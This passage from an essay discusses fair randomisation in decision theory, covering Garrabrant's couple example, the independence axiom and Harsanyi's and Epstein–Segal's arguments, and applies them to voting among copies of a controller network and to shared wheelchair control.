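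Garrabrant's example is a married couple choosing where to live. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston, and they would choose Boston because his preference is stronger. But Bob has an 80% chance of a job offer in California, which he would like much more than either city and which Alice likes about as much as Boston. If the offer comes, they will move there. If it doesn't, they plan to move to Atlanta, since Bob does well in the 80% of cases where he gets the offer. Suppose Alice values Atlanta at 1 and the other places at 0.5, while Bob values Atlanta at 0.2, Boston at 0.6 and California at 1. Without the possible job offer, the geometric mean of their values is 0.55 for Boston and 0.45 for Atlanta. With the 80% chance of an offer, the geometric mean of their expected values is 0.71 if they fall back on Atlanta and 0.68 if they fall back on Boston.

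This violates independence, the axiom that mixing the same chance of a third outcome into two options can't reverse a preference between them. Critics say someone could exploit the couple by waiting until the offer fails and then charging them a penny to switch to Boston. Garrabrant replies that they wouldn't pay, because they stick to the plan they made before they knew whether the offer would fail.

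The usual expected-utility reply to both cases is to describe the outcomes more fully. "A gets the good after a fair draw" and "A gets the good through favouritism" are different outcomes, and a government can value the first more without breaking any axiom. The couple could likewise care whether Bob had his chance at California. The coin toss then matters only for the fairness it brings about. This reply works for these cases, but if we can redescribe outcomes freely, the axioms rule out very little.

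Harsanyi had a different objection. If flipping a coin is better than choosing, then flipping again should be better than accepting the result, and nobody would ever decide. The controller that redraws its side at every step likewise never settles on one. Epstein and Segal reply that after a fair draw, A and B no longer have equal claims, so there is no reason to flip again.

They show how a group could follow that reasoning consistently. Suppose a group maximises the product of its two members' utilities and has one indivisible unit of health, worth 10, and two units of money. One unit of money is worth 2 to a person and both together are worth 3. The group's best plan is to flip a coin for the health and give each person one unit of money. After person 1 wins, the original formula would favour giving all the money to person 2, since 10 × 3 = 30 is more than 12 × 2 = 24. To keep to the plan,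 the group has to update its formula to u₁u₂ + 12u₁ + 2u₂, which gives 172 for the plan and 156 for giving person 2 all the money. The group's goal then depends on what could have happened as well as on what did. A machine can do the equivalent more simply, since it only has to remember which actor it drew.

### Estimates and interests

The comparison with voting is weakest on fairness. Five copies of a network trained on the same reward have no separate interests, so fairness gives no reason to let two outvoted copies steer 40% of the time. Their choices are evidence about which action works. Suppose exactly one gap is open and each actor identifies it correctly 70% of the time, with independent errors. A majority vote of the five then picks the open gap 84% of the time, compared with 70% for following one actor at random. If both gaps are open, either rule gets the machine through, and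 the reasons to prefer a random draw are practical, such as spreading the risk of one faulty controller over many runs.

Shared control mixes the two cases. A wheelchair user has an interest in where the chair goes, and the onboard planner has an estimate of where the obstacles are. Averaging or voting between them ignores that difference. A better arrangement lets the planner rule out commands that would cause a collision and the user's command decide among the rest, which is close to what Trautman's method does when the planner has no strong preference between the safe paths. Even then, the joystick signal is partly an estimate, since the user may not have seen a kerb, and the planner's criteria for a good path may include a preference for speed that the user doesn't share.
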